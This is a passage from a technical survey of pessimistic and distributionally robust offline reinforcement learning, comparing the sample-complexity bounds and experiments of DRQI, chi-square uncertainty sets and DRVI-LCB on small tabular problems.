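It begins by showing that the true model probably lies in the set. Canonne (2020), in *A Short Note on Learning Discrete Distributions*, bounds how far the observed frequencies of $n$ draws from $S$ outcomes can differ from the true probabilities. The total variation radius is that bound, applied to each state-action pair with a failure probability of $\delta/(SA)$. These failure probabilities sum to $\delta$ over all pairs, so $P_0$ lies in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$.

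Now let $\hat\pi$ be the learned policy and write its suboptimality gap as

$$V^{\pi^\star}_{P_0}-V^{\hat\pi}_{P_0} = \big(V^{\pi^\star}_{P_0}-V^{\hat\pi}_{\mathcal P}\big)+\big(V^{\hat\pi}_{\mathcal P}-V^{\hat\pi}_{P_0}\big)$$

The second bracket is the worst value of $\hat\pi$ over the set minus its value under one member of the set, so it cannot be positive, and any loss must come from the first bracket.

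Write $V^\star$ for $V^{\pi^\star}_{P_0}$ and $\hat V$ for $V^{\hat\pi}_{\mathcal P}$, and suppose the algorithm has run long enough that $\hat\pi$ is optimal for the robust problem. In every state, the robust $Q$ of the action it chose is then at least the robust $Q$ of $\pi^\star(s)$. Comparing the two Bellman equations at the action $\pi^\star(s)$ gives

$$V^\star(s)-\hat V(s)\;\le\;\gamma\,\mathbb E_{P_0}\big[V^\star-\hat V\big]+\gamma\Big(\mathbb E_{P_0}[\hat V]-\min_{p}\mathbb E_p[\hat V]\Big)$$

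where the expectations are over the next state. The last term is the error made in a single step. Both $P_0$ and the worst distribution lie within $\kappa$ of the estimate, so they are within $2\kappa$ of each other. Values range from 0 to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, which limits the one-step error to $2\gamma\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. The other term is the original gap, one step later on the path of the optimal policy. Applying the inequality again at each later step adds up the errors along that path:

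$$V^\star(\rho)-\hat V(\rho)\;\le\;\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sum_s d^\star(s)\,\kappa\big(s,\pi^\star(s)\big)$$

where $d^\star(s)$ is the share of time that the optimal policy spends in state $s$.

This sum does not include the radii of actions that the optimal policy never takes. Those radii can be arbitrarily large, so the theorem requires only single-policy concentrability.

The last step turns radii into a number of records. A pair has about $N\mu(s,a)$ visits, and by the definition of $C^\star$ this is at least $N d^\star(s)/C^\star$ for the pairs on the optimal path. With a radius of about $\sqrt{S/N(s,a)}$, the sum is at most

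$$\sqrt{\frac{SC^\star}{N}}\;\sum_s\sqrt{d^\star(s)}\;\le\;S\sqrt{\frac{C^\star}{N}}$$

since the square roots of $S$ probabilities add up to at most $\sqrt S$. Setting the resulting gap equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $N$ gives the theorem. One factor of $S$ comes from the radius and the other from having to spread the records over all the states. The horizon enters the gap twice, through the size of the values and through the number of steps over which errors accumulate, and squaring makes that a fourth power.

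None of these steps uses the fact that $\pi^\star$ is optimal. Wang, Xiong and Zou (2023), in *Achieving the Minimax Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, developed a very similar algorithm in parallel and stated their theorem for any deterministic comparison policy. Like the LCB penalty, DRQI therefore comes close to the best policy that the data cover. A worst-case model keeps missing data from misleading the learner but can't replace those data.

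The theorem is useful for seeing how the number of records required grows, but the constants in its proof are far too large for estimating how many records to collect. For 16 states, an effective horizon of 10 and a coefficient of 2, the proof requires about 17 billion records to guarantee a gap of 1, when the highest possible value is 10.

### The set as a penalty

For the total variation set, the worst case is close to a familiar formula. The adversary can move at most $\kappa$ of probability, and moving it lowers the value by at most the difference between the best and worst next states:

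$$\min_p\,\mathbb E_p[V]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{\hat P}[V]-\kappa\,\big(\max_{s'}V(s')-\min_{s'}V(s')\big)$$

The two sides are equal when the estimated probability of the best next state is at least $\kappa$. DRQI is then equivalent to an LCB method whose penalty is $\gamma\kappa$ times the spread of next-state values.

Robust and lower-confidence-bound (LCB) methods differ when the radius is large. With next-state values of 10, 5 and 0 and estimated probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the expectation is 8. At a radius of 1, subtracting the full spread of 10 would give $-2$, but the minimum expectation over the uncertainty set is 0, because no distribution over these states can have an expectation below the lowest value. An LCB method needs a separate rule to keep its values from falling too low.

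This also lets DRQI choose an action that isn't in the data, if even the worst outcome is acceptable. Suppose the fallen state is worth 5.6 because staff help the robot up after a fall. An unrecorded fast step is then worth at least $1+0.9\times5.6=6.04$, more than the 6 from always moving slowly, so DRQI would correctly take it. A penalty sized for the largest possible value, 10, would rule it out. This argument requires that the reward for the untried action is known and that the list of states includes the worst possible outcome.

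The total variation set usually imposes a larger penalty than an LCB method needs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, limits the error in the expected value of one fixed function $V$ to the spread of $V$ times $\sqrt{\log(2SA/\delta)/(2n)}$. This bound grows very slowly with the number of states. With 16 states, 4 actions and 100 visits to a state-action pair, it is 0.20 of the spread, compared with 0.40 for DRQI. With 1,600 states it is 0.25, while the DRQI radius stays at its maximum of 1 until the pair has more than 1,600 visits.

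Hoeffding's inequality applies to a function chosen before seeing the data, but value iteration computes $V$ from the same data, so an LCB analysis has to deal with that dependence separately. A set that contains the true model gives a valid lower bound for every possible $V$ at once, but this requires a radius larger by a factor of about $\sqrt S$, which makes the method more cautious.

DRQI's caution can make the warehouse robot perform worse even with two states. The logarithmic term now dominates the radius, which is about $\sqrt{10.15/n}$. Suppose the log has unlimited slow steps and 5% of its fast steps end in a fall, which is the true rate. With 2,000 fast steps the radius is 0.07, so DRQI plans for a fall probability of 0.12 and values the fast pace at 4.8. It picks the slow pace and loses 0.90, although ordinary value iteration would almost always choose correctly with that much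 data. DRQI needs about 17,500 fast steps before it switches to the fast pace.

If the log instead has the same number of steps at each pace, the worst-case model adds the same probability of a fall to both, and DRQI ranks the fast pace higher from the start. The caution mostly penalises whichever action has fewer records, which helps if that action is bad but hurts if it is good.

### How the data requirement compares

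LCB methods had reached a better rate before DRQI appeared. Li and colleagues' 2022 bound, which matches the lower bound, requires fewer records than DRQI's by a factor of $S/(1-\gamma)$. Rashidinejad and colleagues' earlier LCB bound scales with $S$ rather than $S^2$, but with the fifth power of the effective horizon rather than the fourth. DRQI's bound is smaller than this earlier one only when the number of states is below the effective horizon.

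Using a set of models for pessimism also predates DRQI. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, look for the policy with the best worst-case value over all models that fit the data well on average. In the form that Wang, Xiong and Zou give, the set contains every model $P$ with

$$\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\,\|\hat P_{s,a}-P_{s,a}\|^2\,\big]\le\zeta$$

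where $\mathcal D$ is the dataset and $\zeta$ is a single error budget for the whole model. A pair that makes up one record in a thousand has a weight of 0.001, so the adversary can change it a great deal at little cost. This is pessimistic in the right places. But spending the budget on one pair leaves less for the others, so the set is not rectangular and finding the best policy can be NP-hard.

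*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) approximates such a problem by training the model against the policy. Wang, Xiong and Zou object that this approach has no theoretical guarantee. DRQI instead gives every state-action pair its own budget, which adds caution but keeps the problem easy to solve.

The table lists the rates, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column compares each rate with the lower bound for 16 states, 4 actions and an effective horizon of 10.

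| Result | Kind of pessimism | Records needed, up to constants and logs | Multiple of the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | any | $SC^\star/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ | 1 |
| Li and colleagues | LCB penalty | $SC^\star/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ | 1 |
| Rashidinejad and colleagues | LCB penalty | $SC^\star/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2)$ | 100 |
| Panaganti and colleagues | one set per pair | $S^2C^\star/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ | 160 |
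| Uehara and Sun | one budget for the whole model | $S^2AC^\star/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ | 640 |

Panaganti and colleagues derived the entry for Uehara and Sun from Uehara and Sun's paper. Wang, Xiong and Zou list the same method with $S$ in place of $S^2A$, so the comparison with DRQI is less certain than those in the other rows. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove the lower bound with $C^\star-1$ in place of $C^\star$. Their bound is zero when the coefficient is 1, because the data then come from the optimal policy and copying them is enough.

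Panaganti and colleagues expected that a variance-based analysis could close the gap between their result and the lower bound, but they left it for later work because the worst-case operator makes that analysis harder. Wang, Xiong and Zou had already found another approach.

### A smaller set that need not contain the truth

The first half of Wang, Xiong and Zou's paper takes much the same approach as DRQI, with a total variation set around the observed frequencies. An early version claimed a rate of $SC^\star/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$, better than DRQI's by a factor of $S$. Panaganti and colleagues traced the difference to an error in the proof, which had applied Hoeffding's inequality, a result about the average of a single number, to the distance between two distributions. Total variation is the largest error in the probability of any group of next states, and 16 states form more than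 65,000 groups, so a bound that holds for one group can easily fail for another.

The error is large enough to matter. Suppose the true next-state distribution is uniform over 16 states and the data contain 100 visits to the state-action pair. The observed frequencies then differ from the truth by about 0.155 in total variation on average. With 4 actions and $\delta=0.05$, the early version's radius is 0.095 on the same scale, so the set usually excludes the model it was meant to contain.

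Wang, Xiong and Zou corrected this in a later version by putting a factor of $S$ inside the square root, which raises the radius in the example to 0.38, close to DRQI's 0.40. The abstract now gives the rate as $S^2C^\star/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$, the same as DRQI's, although some passages in the text still give the old rate.

The second half of the paper holds the more interesting idea. Covering the true model is more than the learner needs. It is enough that the robust value of the learned policy does not exceed its true value by much, and that only requires control over the error in one expected value per pair. Wang, Xiong and Zou therefore use a chi-square set with radius

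$$\kappa(s,a)=\frac{48\log(4N/\delta)}{N(s,a)}$$

DRQI's chi-square radius has an additional factor of $S$, because that set has to contain the true distribution. The worst case over a chi-square set lowers the expectation by at most $\sqrt{\kappa\,\mathrm{Var}(V)}$, so here the loss is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{48\log(4N/\delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P}(V)}{N(s,a)}}$$

This has the same form as the main term of Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the error of an average using its variance. A total variation set can't reproduce this form because its penalty depends on the range of the values, not their variance.

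The smaller radius removes one factor of $S$ from the data requirement. Using the variance removes a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. A single step can have a large next-state variance, but the total reward along a path never exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the variance cannot be at its maximum on every step. The result is a requirement of order

$$\frac{SC^\star}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\mu_{\min}^2}$$

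where $\mu_{\min}$ is the share of the data that belongs to the rarest recorded pair. The first term matches the lower bound. The second is a burn-in cost, the smallest dataset for which the guarantee applies at all.

The burn-in condition limits an error that the chi-square set does not cover. If a log of 20 fast steps happens to contain no falls, the observed next-state variance is zero and the set applies no penalty, however uncertain the estimate is. Bernstein's inequality accounts for this error with a second term, which shrinks as $1/N(s,a)$. In the proof, this term contributes an error of about $1/((1-\gamma)^2N\mu_{\min})$, and the burn-in condition keeps it no larger than the main error.

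State-action pairs with no data need separate treatment, because a chi-square set cannot add next states that have zero probability under the distribution at its centre. Wang, Xiong and Zou assign an unrecorded action zero reward and assume it returns to the same state. Taking it only wastes a step, so its value never exceeds that of the best recorded action, and a tie-breaking rule favours recorded actions when the values are equal.

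If fast steps make up 1% of the robot's log, the burn-in cost is about 100,000 records, of which about 1,000 are fast steps. A state-action pair that appears once in 10,000 records raises it to a billion, even if the best policy never uses that pair. For a dataset spread evenly over 1,000 states and 10 actions, the burn-in cost is also about a billion records and exceeds the first term until $\varepsilon$ falls below 0.1. The total variation bound with the same coefficient requires even more, about 100 billion records at $\varepsilon=1$.

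Panaganti and colleagues noted this limitation, since the condition makes the data requirement quadratic in the numbers of states and actions. The paper's title originally included "minimax optimal", but it had become *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning* by the time the paper appeared in a journal in June 2024. The word "asymptotically" is accurate. Li and colleagues' LCB penalty reaches the same rate without a burn-in requirement, so the chi-square set matches the best penalty only on large datasets.

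The constant of 48 also matters on small problems. With 16 states, 4,000 records and 100 visits to a pair, the chi-square penalty can reach about 2.5 standard deviations of the next-state value, so it can exceed the total variation penalty when the standard deviation is more than about a sixth of the spread. The smaller set's theoretical advantage appears only when there are many states.

### The frozen lake

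Panaganti and colleagues tested DRQI with the total variation set on FrozenLake, a standard toy problem with 16 states and 4 actions. The player has to cross a grid of ice from a start to a goal without falling into a hole, and can slip in an unintended direction. Panaganti and colleagues compared DRQI with ordinary value iteration on the estimated model and with the two LCB methods, from Rashidinejad and colleagues and from Li and colleagues.

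In the partial-coverage data, half the weight goes to the optimal action and half to a randomly chosen one, and most state-action pairs have few records or none. DRQI found the optimal policy with about 4,000 records, while ordinary value iteration had not found it after 100,000. DRQI did better than Rashidinejad and colleagues' method and slightly worse than Li and colleagues'.

More data of the same kind would probably not have fixed ordinary value iteration. If an action never appears in some state, the uniform estimate treats it as a jump to a random square. From most of the board, this jump looks attractive because it may well land closer to the goal, and no amount of data on other actions corrects the estimate. DRQI assumes that the unknown action leads to the worst square, so it avoids that action. The printed formula, read literally, sets the radius to zero for unvisited pairs. DRQI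 would then have had the same flaw, so its success also supports the reading in the appendix.

DRQI succeeded while its uncertainty sets were still large. If the 4,000 records are spread evenly over the states, the optimal action in each state has at least 125 records, which gives a radius of about 0.36 or a little less. The worst case then still moves more than a third of the probability. This puts the computed value of the policy far below its true value, but DRQI still ranked the actions correctly.

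The near tie with the LCB methods is slightly stronger evidence for DRQI than the curves alone show, because Panaganti and colleagues had to tune the constants in both LCB penalties, while DRQI ran with the radius given by the theory. But the tie is on one problem with 16 states, where the extra $\sqrt S$ in the radius is only a factor of four. With thousands of states, the same formula would leave most sets at their maximum size unless the dataset were enormous.

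With full coverage, where every pair has the same number of samples, ordinary value iteration found the optimal policy with fewer samples than DRQI. Equal counts give every pair the same radius, so DRQI solves the problem as if every move were less reliable than it is. Its policy becomes optimal once the radius is too small to change any decision. DRQI still outperformed both LCB methods on these data.

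Wang, Xiong and Zou ran similar tests on FrozenLake and on a randomly generated problem with 30 states and 20 actions. They added 40 records at a time and averaged ten runs. Their worst-case method and Li and colleagues' LCB method converged at similar speeds, while value iteration without pessimism was much slower and sometimes settled on a suboptimal policy. Both sets of experiments tested the learned policy in the same environment that had produced the data.

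## How much data is needed when the dynamics really change?

Unlike DRQI's sets, which shrink as the log grows, a set that protects against changed dynamics keeps the same mismatch radius $\sigma$. The aim is now to find a policy whose robust value over the set of radius $\sigma$ around $P_0$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Sampling error still affects where the set is centered, because $P_0$ is estimated from the log.

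A KL radius of about 0.0207, for example, lets the fall probability of a fast step rise from 0.05 to 0.10. The robust value is then 5.26 for the fast pace and 6 for the slow one, because slow steps never end in a fall and a KL set cannot add outcomes that have zero probability. Suppose the learner centers a set of this radius on the observed frequencies. If fewer than about 3.2% of the logged fast steps ended in a fall, the worst-case fall probability in the set is below 7.4%, the level at which the slow pace becomes better. The learner then picks the fast pace and loses 0.74 of robust value. This happens in about 26% of logs with 100 fast steps.

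### Results that need data on every action

The direct method, used in the example, estimates $P_0$ from observed transition frequencies, puts a KL set of radius $\sigma$ around each estimated distribution and runs robust value iteration. Shi and Chi call it distributionally robust value iteration (DRVI). The set accounts for changed dynamics but not for sampling error, which only enough data can limit, so every state-action pair has to appear often in the data.

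That volume is harder to bound than in ordinary offline learning. In the ordinary Bellman update, the estimation error is $\sum_{s'}(\hat P-P_0)(s')V(s')$, the difference between an average and its mean. In the dual form of the KL update, the error at a given $\lambda$ is

$$\lambda\,\left|\log\frac{\mathbb E_{\hat P}\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big]}{\mathbb E_{P_0}\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big]}\right|$$

The estimation error depends on the ratio of the estimated average of the weights $e^{-V/\lambda}$ to the true average. The weights are largest for the worst next states, so when $\lambda$ is small, one rare, bad next state can supply nearly the whole average. If the dataset contains that state twice as often as expected, the ratio roughly doubles.

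Dividing the absolute error by the smallest possible weight gives a crude bound on the ratio. Values go up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so that weight can be as small as $e^{-1/(\lambda(1-\gamma))}$, and the bound becomes exponential in the effective horizon. If the hidden constant in the exponent is 1, the factor is about 22,000 at an effective horizon of 10 and about $10^{43}$ at 100. The bound in *Finite-Sample Regret Bound for Distributionally Robust Offline Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2021) contains a constant of this form. That constant also depends on an optimal dual variable, which Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2021) point out has no explicit formula in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*. The bound in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2021) also contains an exponential,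 even though they could sample from a simulator.

The exponential term is avoidable because the relative error of the average cannot exceed the largest relative error in any single next-state probability. Let $P_{\min}$ be the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. After $n$ visits, frequencies are off by at most about $1/\sqrt n$, so the relative error is at most about $1/(P_{\min}\sqrt n)$. The required number of visits then grows with $1/P_{\min}^2$, as in the bound that Yang and colleagues proved. They concluded that robust problems had been wrongly believed to be exponentially harder.

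However, the absolute error is smaller for rare events. For a next state of probability $p$ it is about $\sqrt{p/n}$, so the relative error is $1/\sqrt{np}$ and the dependence falls to $1/P_{\min}$. Shi and Chi reached this rate and also removed a factor of $S$. Yang and colleagues control the error for all policies at once. There are $A^S$ deterministic policies, so this multiplies the samples per pair by about $S\log A$.

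| Result | Data | Records needed, up to constants and logs |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | log with every pair | $S^2A\,e^{O(1/(1-\gamma))}/((1-\gamma)^4\sigma^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Panaganti and Kalathil | simulator | $S^2A\,e^{O(1/(1-\gamma))}/((1-\gamma)^4\sigma^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Yang and colleagues | simulator | $S^2A/(P_{\min}^2(1-\gamma)^4\sigma^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Shi and Chi | every pair equally often | $SA/(P_{\min}(1-\gamma)^4\sigma^2\varepsilon^2)$ |

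The entries follow Shi and Chi's comparison. Yang and colleagues quote the Zhou bound with $(1-\gamma)^2$ instead of $(1-\gamma)^4$, a small difference compared with the exponential term. They also extend their own result to logged data by replacing $SA$ with $1/\mu_{\min}$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the share of the rarest recorded state-action pair.

The saving of a factor of $S$ is smaller than it looks if actions can lead to many states. When a state-action pair has $k$ possible next states, at least one has probability $1/k$ or less, so $1/P_{\min}$ is at least $k$. If any state can come next, then $k = S$ and Shi and Chi's requirement is again at least of order $S^2A$.

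### Coverage when the model may change

Shi and Chi sought a guarantee for changed dynamics that holds under partial data coverage, a more ambitious goal than a better rate for complete data. According to their paper, theirs was the first such guarantee.

Let $\pi^\star$ be the policy with the highest robust value. How often it visits each state depends on the model, so the robust single-policy clipped concentrability coefficient takes the worst model in the set:

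$$C^\star_{\mathrm{rob}} = \max_{s,a}\;\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\;\frac{\min\{d^{\pi^\star,P}(s,a),\,1/S\}}{\mu(s,a)}$$

Here $d^{\pi^\star,P}$ is the occupancy of $\pi^\star$ under model $P$, while the behaviour distribution $\mu$ comes from the nominal model. Li and colleagues introduced the cap of $1/S$ for ordinary offline learning.

Suppose the slow pace earned only 0.5 per step. The fast pace would then be best even on a polished floor, with a return of 5.26 against 5 for the slow pace. A robot that always uses the fast pace spends 31% of its discounted time fallen when the floor is dry and 47% when it is polished. If the log comes from this robot on the dry floor, the coefficient is 1 without mismatch and about 1.5 with it.

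Rare transitions can raise it much more. A KL radius of 0.1 can raise the probability of a one-in-a-thousand transition to about 3.7%. The state that follows may then count for 37 times its frequency in the log, up to the cap. But under every model in a KL set, $\pi^\star$ can reach only states that it could also reach in the nominal environment. So if the data contain every state-action pair that $\pi^\star$ visits there, $C^\star_{\mathrm{rob}}$ is finite.

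The coefficient can be as small as $1/S$. It is at most $A$ when every pair appears equally often, so the last row of the table follows from the general result.

### DRVI-LCB

Shi and Chi's algorithm, DRVI-LCB, keeps DRVI's KL set for changed dynamics and adds an LCB penalty $b(s,a)$ for sampling error. (A single larger set can also do both jobs.) With known rewards and a discount factor, it starts from $Q=0$ and repeats this update until the values settle, with $V(s)=\max_aQ(s,a)$:

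$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow\max\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big(-\lambda\log\mathbb E_{\hat P_{s,a}}\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big]-\lambda\sigma\Big)-b(s,a),\;0\Big\}$$

The inner maximum is the KL dual. The paper's printed dual update omits the factor $\gamma$ that appears in the preceding equation. Subtracting a fixed penalty and cutting off at zero do not affect the contraction argument, so the values still converge.

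Apart from small terms of order $1/N$, the penalty is

$$b(s,a)=\min\left\{\frac{c}{\sigma(1-\gamma)}\sqrt{\frac{L}{\hat P_{\min}(s,a)\,N(s,a)}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right\},\qquad L=\log\frac{2(1+\sigma)N^3S}{(1-\gamma)\delta}$$

where $\hat P_{\min}(s,a)$ is the smallest positive frequency among the observed next states, $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits to the pair, $N$ is the number of records, $\delta$ is the accepted failure probability and $c$ is a constant. A pair with no records gets the full $1/(1-\gamma)$, which cancels any value it could have.

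The square root is the relative error from before. It multiplies $\lambda$, so bounding the penalty also requires an upper bound on $\lambda$, which introduces the factor $1/\sigma$. The term $-\lambda\log\mathbb E[e^{-V/\lambda}]$ is at most the expectation of $V$, which is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. If $\lambda$ is above $1/(\sigma(1-\gamma))$, subtracting $\lambda\sigma$ therefore makes the dual objective negative. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the objective approaches the lowest next-state value, which is never negative, so the best $\lambda$ is at most $1/(\sigma(1-\gamma))$.

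This makes the penalty very large for small radii. Shi and Chi prove their theorem for a sufficiently large $c$ but don't give its value. Even with $c=1$, a radius of 0.0207 and $\delta=0.05$, the warehouse robot would need about 40 million slow steps before the penalty dropped below the reward of 0.6. Until then, DRVI-LCB values both paces at zero, so it has no basis for choosing between them.

### Records from the same episode

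The discounted version assumes that each record is drawn independently, with a state-action pair from $\mu$ and then a next state from $P_0$. Real logs consist of episodes, in which each record's next state is the starting state of the following record. How often a state appears therefore depends on the transitions the learner is trying to estimate.

For problems with a fixed horizon of $H$ steps, Shi and Chi remove this dependence with a subsampling scheme from Li and colleagues. It splits the episodes into two halves and counts, in the auxiliary half, how often each state $s$ occurs at each step $h$. From this count $N^{\mathrm{aux}}_h(s)$ it subtracts a safety margin:

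$$N^{\mathrm{trim}}_h(s)=\max\Big\{N^{\mathrm{aux}}_h(s)-10\sqrt{N^{\mathrm{aux}}_h(s)\log(HS/\delta)},\;0\Big\}$$

It then draws that many transitions at random from the main half. This number is computed from different episodes than the ones that supply the next states, and the margin makes it very likely that the main half has enough transitions. With high probability, the sampled transitions have the same distribution as a set of independent transitions.

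The margin removes a large share of the records in a small dataset. With 50 states, 100 steps and $\delta=0.05$, it leaves about 6,600 records for a state that occurs 10,000 times at a given step in the auxiliary half, and none for a state that occurs fewer than about 1,150 times.

The discounted problem still has a second kind of dependence, because every pass of value iteration reuses the same data. Shi and Chi handle it with a leave-one-out analysis, which compares the computed values with values from auxiliary problems that are built so these values do not depend on the samples in question.

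### The guarantee and its burn-in cost

With high probability, DRVI-LCB finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best robust value once the number of records exceeds the order of

$$\frac{SC^\star_{\mathrm{rob}}}{P^\star_{\min}(1-\gamma)^4\sigma^2\varepsilon^2}\;+\;\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}P^{\mathrm b}_{\min}}$$

Here $P^\star_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability of any transition that $\pi^\star$ can cause in the nominal model, and $P^{\mathrm b}_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability over all recorded pairs. For a horizon of $H$ steps, the first term becomes $SC^\star_{\mathrm{rob}}H^5/(P^\star_{\min}\sigma^2\varepsilon^2)$.

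The proof follows the same path as DRQI's, with one difference that explains the new coefficient. Write $V^\star$ for the best robust value and $\hat V$ for the computed one. The penalty makes $\hat V$ a lower bound on the robust value of the learned policy, so the loss is at most $V^\star-\hat V$. Let $\tilde P$ be the model in the true uncertainty set that is worst for $\hat V$. Comparing the two Bellman equations at the action $\pi^\star(s)$ gives

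$$V^\star(s)-\hat V(s)\;\le\;\gamma\,\mathbb E_{\tilde P}\big[V^\star-\hat V\big]+2\,b\big(s,\pi^\star(s)\big)$$

Repeating this adds up the penalties along the path that $\pi^\star$ follows under $\tilde P$. DRQI's errors added up along the path in the nominal model. Nobody knows $\tilde P$ before seeing the data, so the data must cover $\pi^\star$ under every model in the set. With that coverage, the penalties add up to the order of

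$$\frac{1}{\sigma(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{SC^\star_{\mathrm{rob}}}{P^\star_{\min}N}}$$

and setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives the first term of the requirement.

The burn-in cost comes from working with relative errors, which are only under control once each possible next state of each recorded pair has had a fair chance to appear. If 1% of the robot's log consists of fast steps, the burn-in cost is $1/(0.01\times0.05)=2{,}000$ records, times a constant and a logarithm. A pair that makes up one record in a million raises the burn-in cost to at least a million records, even if $\pi^\star$ never uses that pair.

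### How close this is to the best possible

Shi and Chi prove two lower bounds, which hold for any algorithm, each for a limited range of radii.

| Mismatch radius | Lower bound | Factor by which DRVI-LCB's bound exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| up to $(1-\gamma)/20$ | $SC^\star_{\mathrm{rob}}/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ | $1/(P^\star_{\min}(1-\gamma)\sigma^2)$ |
| between $\log(1/P^\star_{\min})-6$ and $\log(1/P^\star_{\min})-5$ | $SC^\star_{\mathrm{rob}}/(P^\star_{\min}(1-\gamma)^2\sigma^2\varepsilon^2)$ | $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ |

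The claim of near-optimality in the paper's title rests on the row for large radii, where the two bounds differ only in their dependence on the horizon. That range of radii is narrow and rather extreme. At a radius of $\log(1/P_{\min})$, a KL set already allows the worst possible next state to occur with certainty. The lower bounds also assume an effective horizon of at least $2e^8$, about 6,000, and at that length the remaining gap of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ between the bounds is a factor of about 36 million.

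Shi and Chi left the lower bound open for the radii in between. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) have since proved lower bounds for data with the same number of samples for every state-action pair, in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*. These bounds also apply to offline learning, since an offline dataset may be balanced in this way. At a radius of about 1, the learner needs at least on the order of $SA/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ records. The fourth power of the effective horizon in DRVI-LCB's bound is therefore unavoidable at that radius, and the gap between the upper and lower bounds on such data is a factor of at most $1/P_{\min}$.

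### The bound as the radius goes to zero

The first term of DRVI-LCB's data requirement quadruples when $\sigma$ is halved, and it grows without bound as $\sigma$ goes to zero. Yet at $\sigma=0$ the problem is ordinary offline learning, which needs only $SC^\star/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ records with Li and colleagues' penalty. Shrinking the set of possible changes cannot make the task infinitely hard, so the divergence must be a defect of the method or its analysis.

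A learner can ignore the mismatch when the radius is very small. A KL radius of $\sigma$ allows a total variation distance of at most $\sqrt{\sigma/2}$, which lowers the value of any policy by at most $\gamma\sqrt{\sigma/2}/(1-\gamma)^2$. At an effective horizon of 10 and a radius of 0.0002, this is 0.9 out of a possible 10. An ordinary pessimistic method that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best nominal value is therefore within $\varepsilon+0.9$ of the best robust value, with the same sample complexity as in ordinary offline reinforcement learning.

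For larger radii the trouble lies in the penalty, which multiplies the relative error by the largest possible $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is large, the weights $e^{-V/\lambda}$ are all close to 1. Errors in the probabilities sum to zero, so only the differences between the weights matter, and these are at most about $V/\lambda$. The factor of $\lambda$ cancels. Using this estimate for $\lambda$ above $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the original one below it bounds the error by a constant times

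$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L}{P_{\min}N(s,a)}}$$

for every radius, with no $1/\sigma$. Put into the proof above, this would give a requirement of $SC^\star_{\mathrm{rob}}/(P^\star_{\min}(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ for radii below 1. That is finite at $\sigma=0$ but still exceeds the ordinary rate by $1/(P^\star_{\min}(1-\gamma))$.

The published improvements concern other kinds of data. Wang, Bastian and colleagues prove that, with a simulator, robust value iteration needs no more data than ordinary learning, up to constants and logarithms, when $\sigma$ is below both $(1-\gamma)^2$ and $P_{\min}$. Their result extends to a dataset of independent records that contains every state-action pair, because the learner can discard surplus records until all pairs have equally many. The number of samples needed then scales with about $1/\mu_{\min}$ instead of $SA$. The result does not extend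 to partial coverage, the case DRVI-LCB was designed for. For learning by interaction, the KL bound in *ORVIT* (2025) still has $\sigma^2P_{\min}$ in the denominator and also includes an exponential in the square of the horizon.

### The gambler's problem

Shi and Chi tested DRVI-LCB on a textbook problem in which a gambler bets on coin flips. The state is the gambler's balance, from 0 to 50, and the action is the stake. The game ends when the balance reaches 0 or 50, or after 100 bets, and only reaching 50 earns a reward. The gambler wins a bet if the coin lands heads, which has probability 0.6 in the nominal model.

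In the first comparison, which concerns sampling error, Shi and Chi set the mismatch radius to 0.1 and tested DRVI-LCB against DRVI, which uses the same uncertainty set without a penalty. They averaged the results over ten runs. With 100 samples for every balance, stake and time step, DRVI-LCB's policy lost less robust value from every starting balance. Both methods improved as the number of samples rose to 5,000, but DRVI-LCB needed fewer samples to reach the same loss. It also outperformed DRVI as the number of states varied from 25 to 250.

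These datasets are larger than they sound. The game has 676 combinations of balance and stake, so 100 samples of each at each of 100 steps come to about 6.8 million transitions, all to learn the bias of one coin. (Neither method knows that all the flips share it.)

The penalty helps even when every action has the same number of samples, perhaps partly because of the term $\hat P_{\min}$. If a stake's sample happens to contain too many heads, the frequency of tails, the rarer outcome, is too low, which raises the penalty. The penalty is about 15% higher at 70% heads than at 60%, so actions that look good by luck are penalized most.

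To test changed dynamics, Shi and Chi trained DRVI-LCB on 1,000 samples of each combination with radii of 0.01 and 0.2, then played 3,000 episodes with coins whose chance of heads ranged from 0.25 to 0.75. They compared the resulting policies with the best ordinary policy for the nominal coin, computed from the exact model. The ordinary policy won most often when the coin was close to the nominal one, but did much worse than the robust policies when the chance of heads fell below about 0.5.

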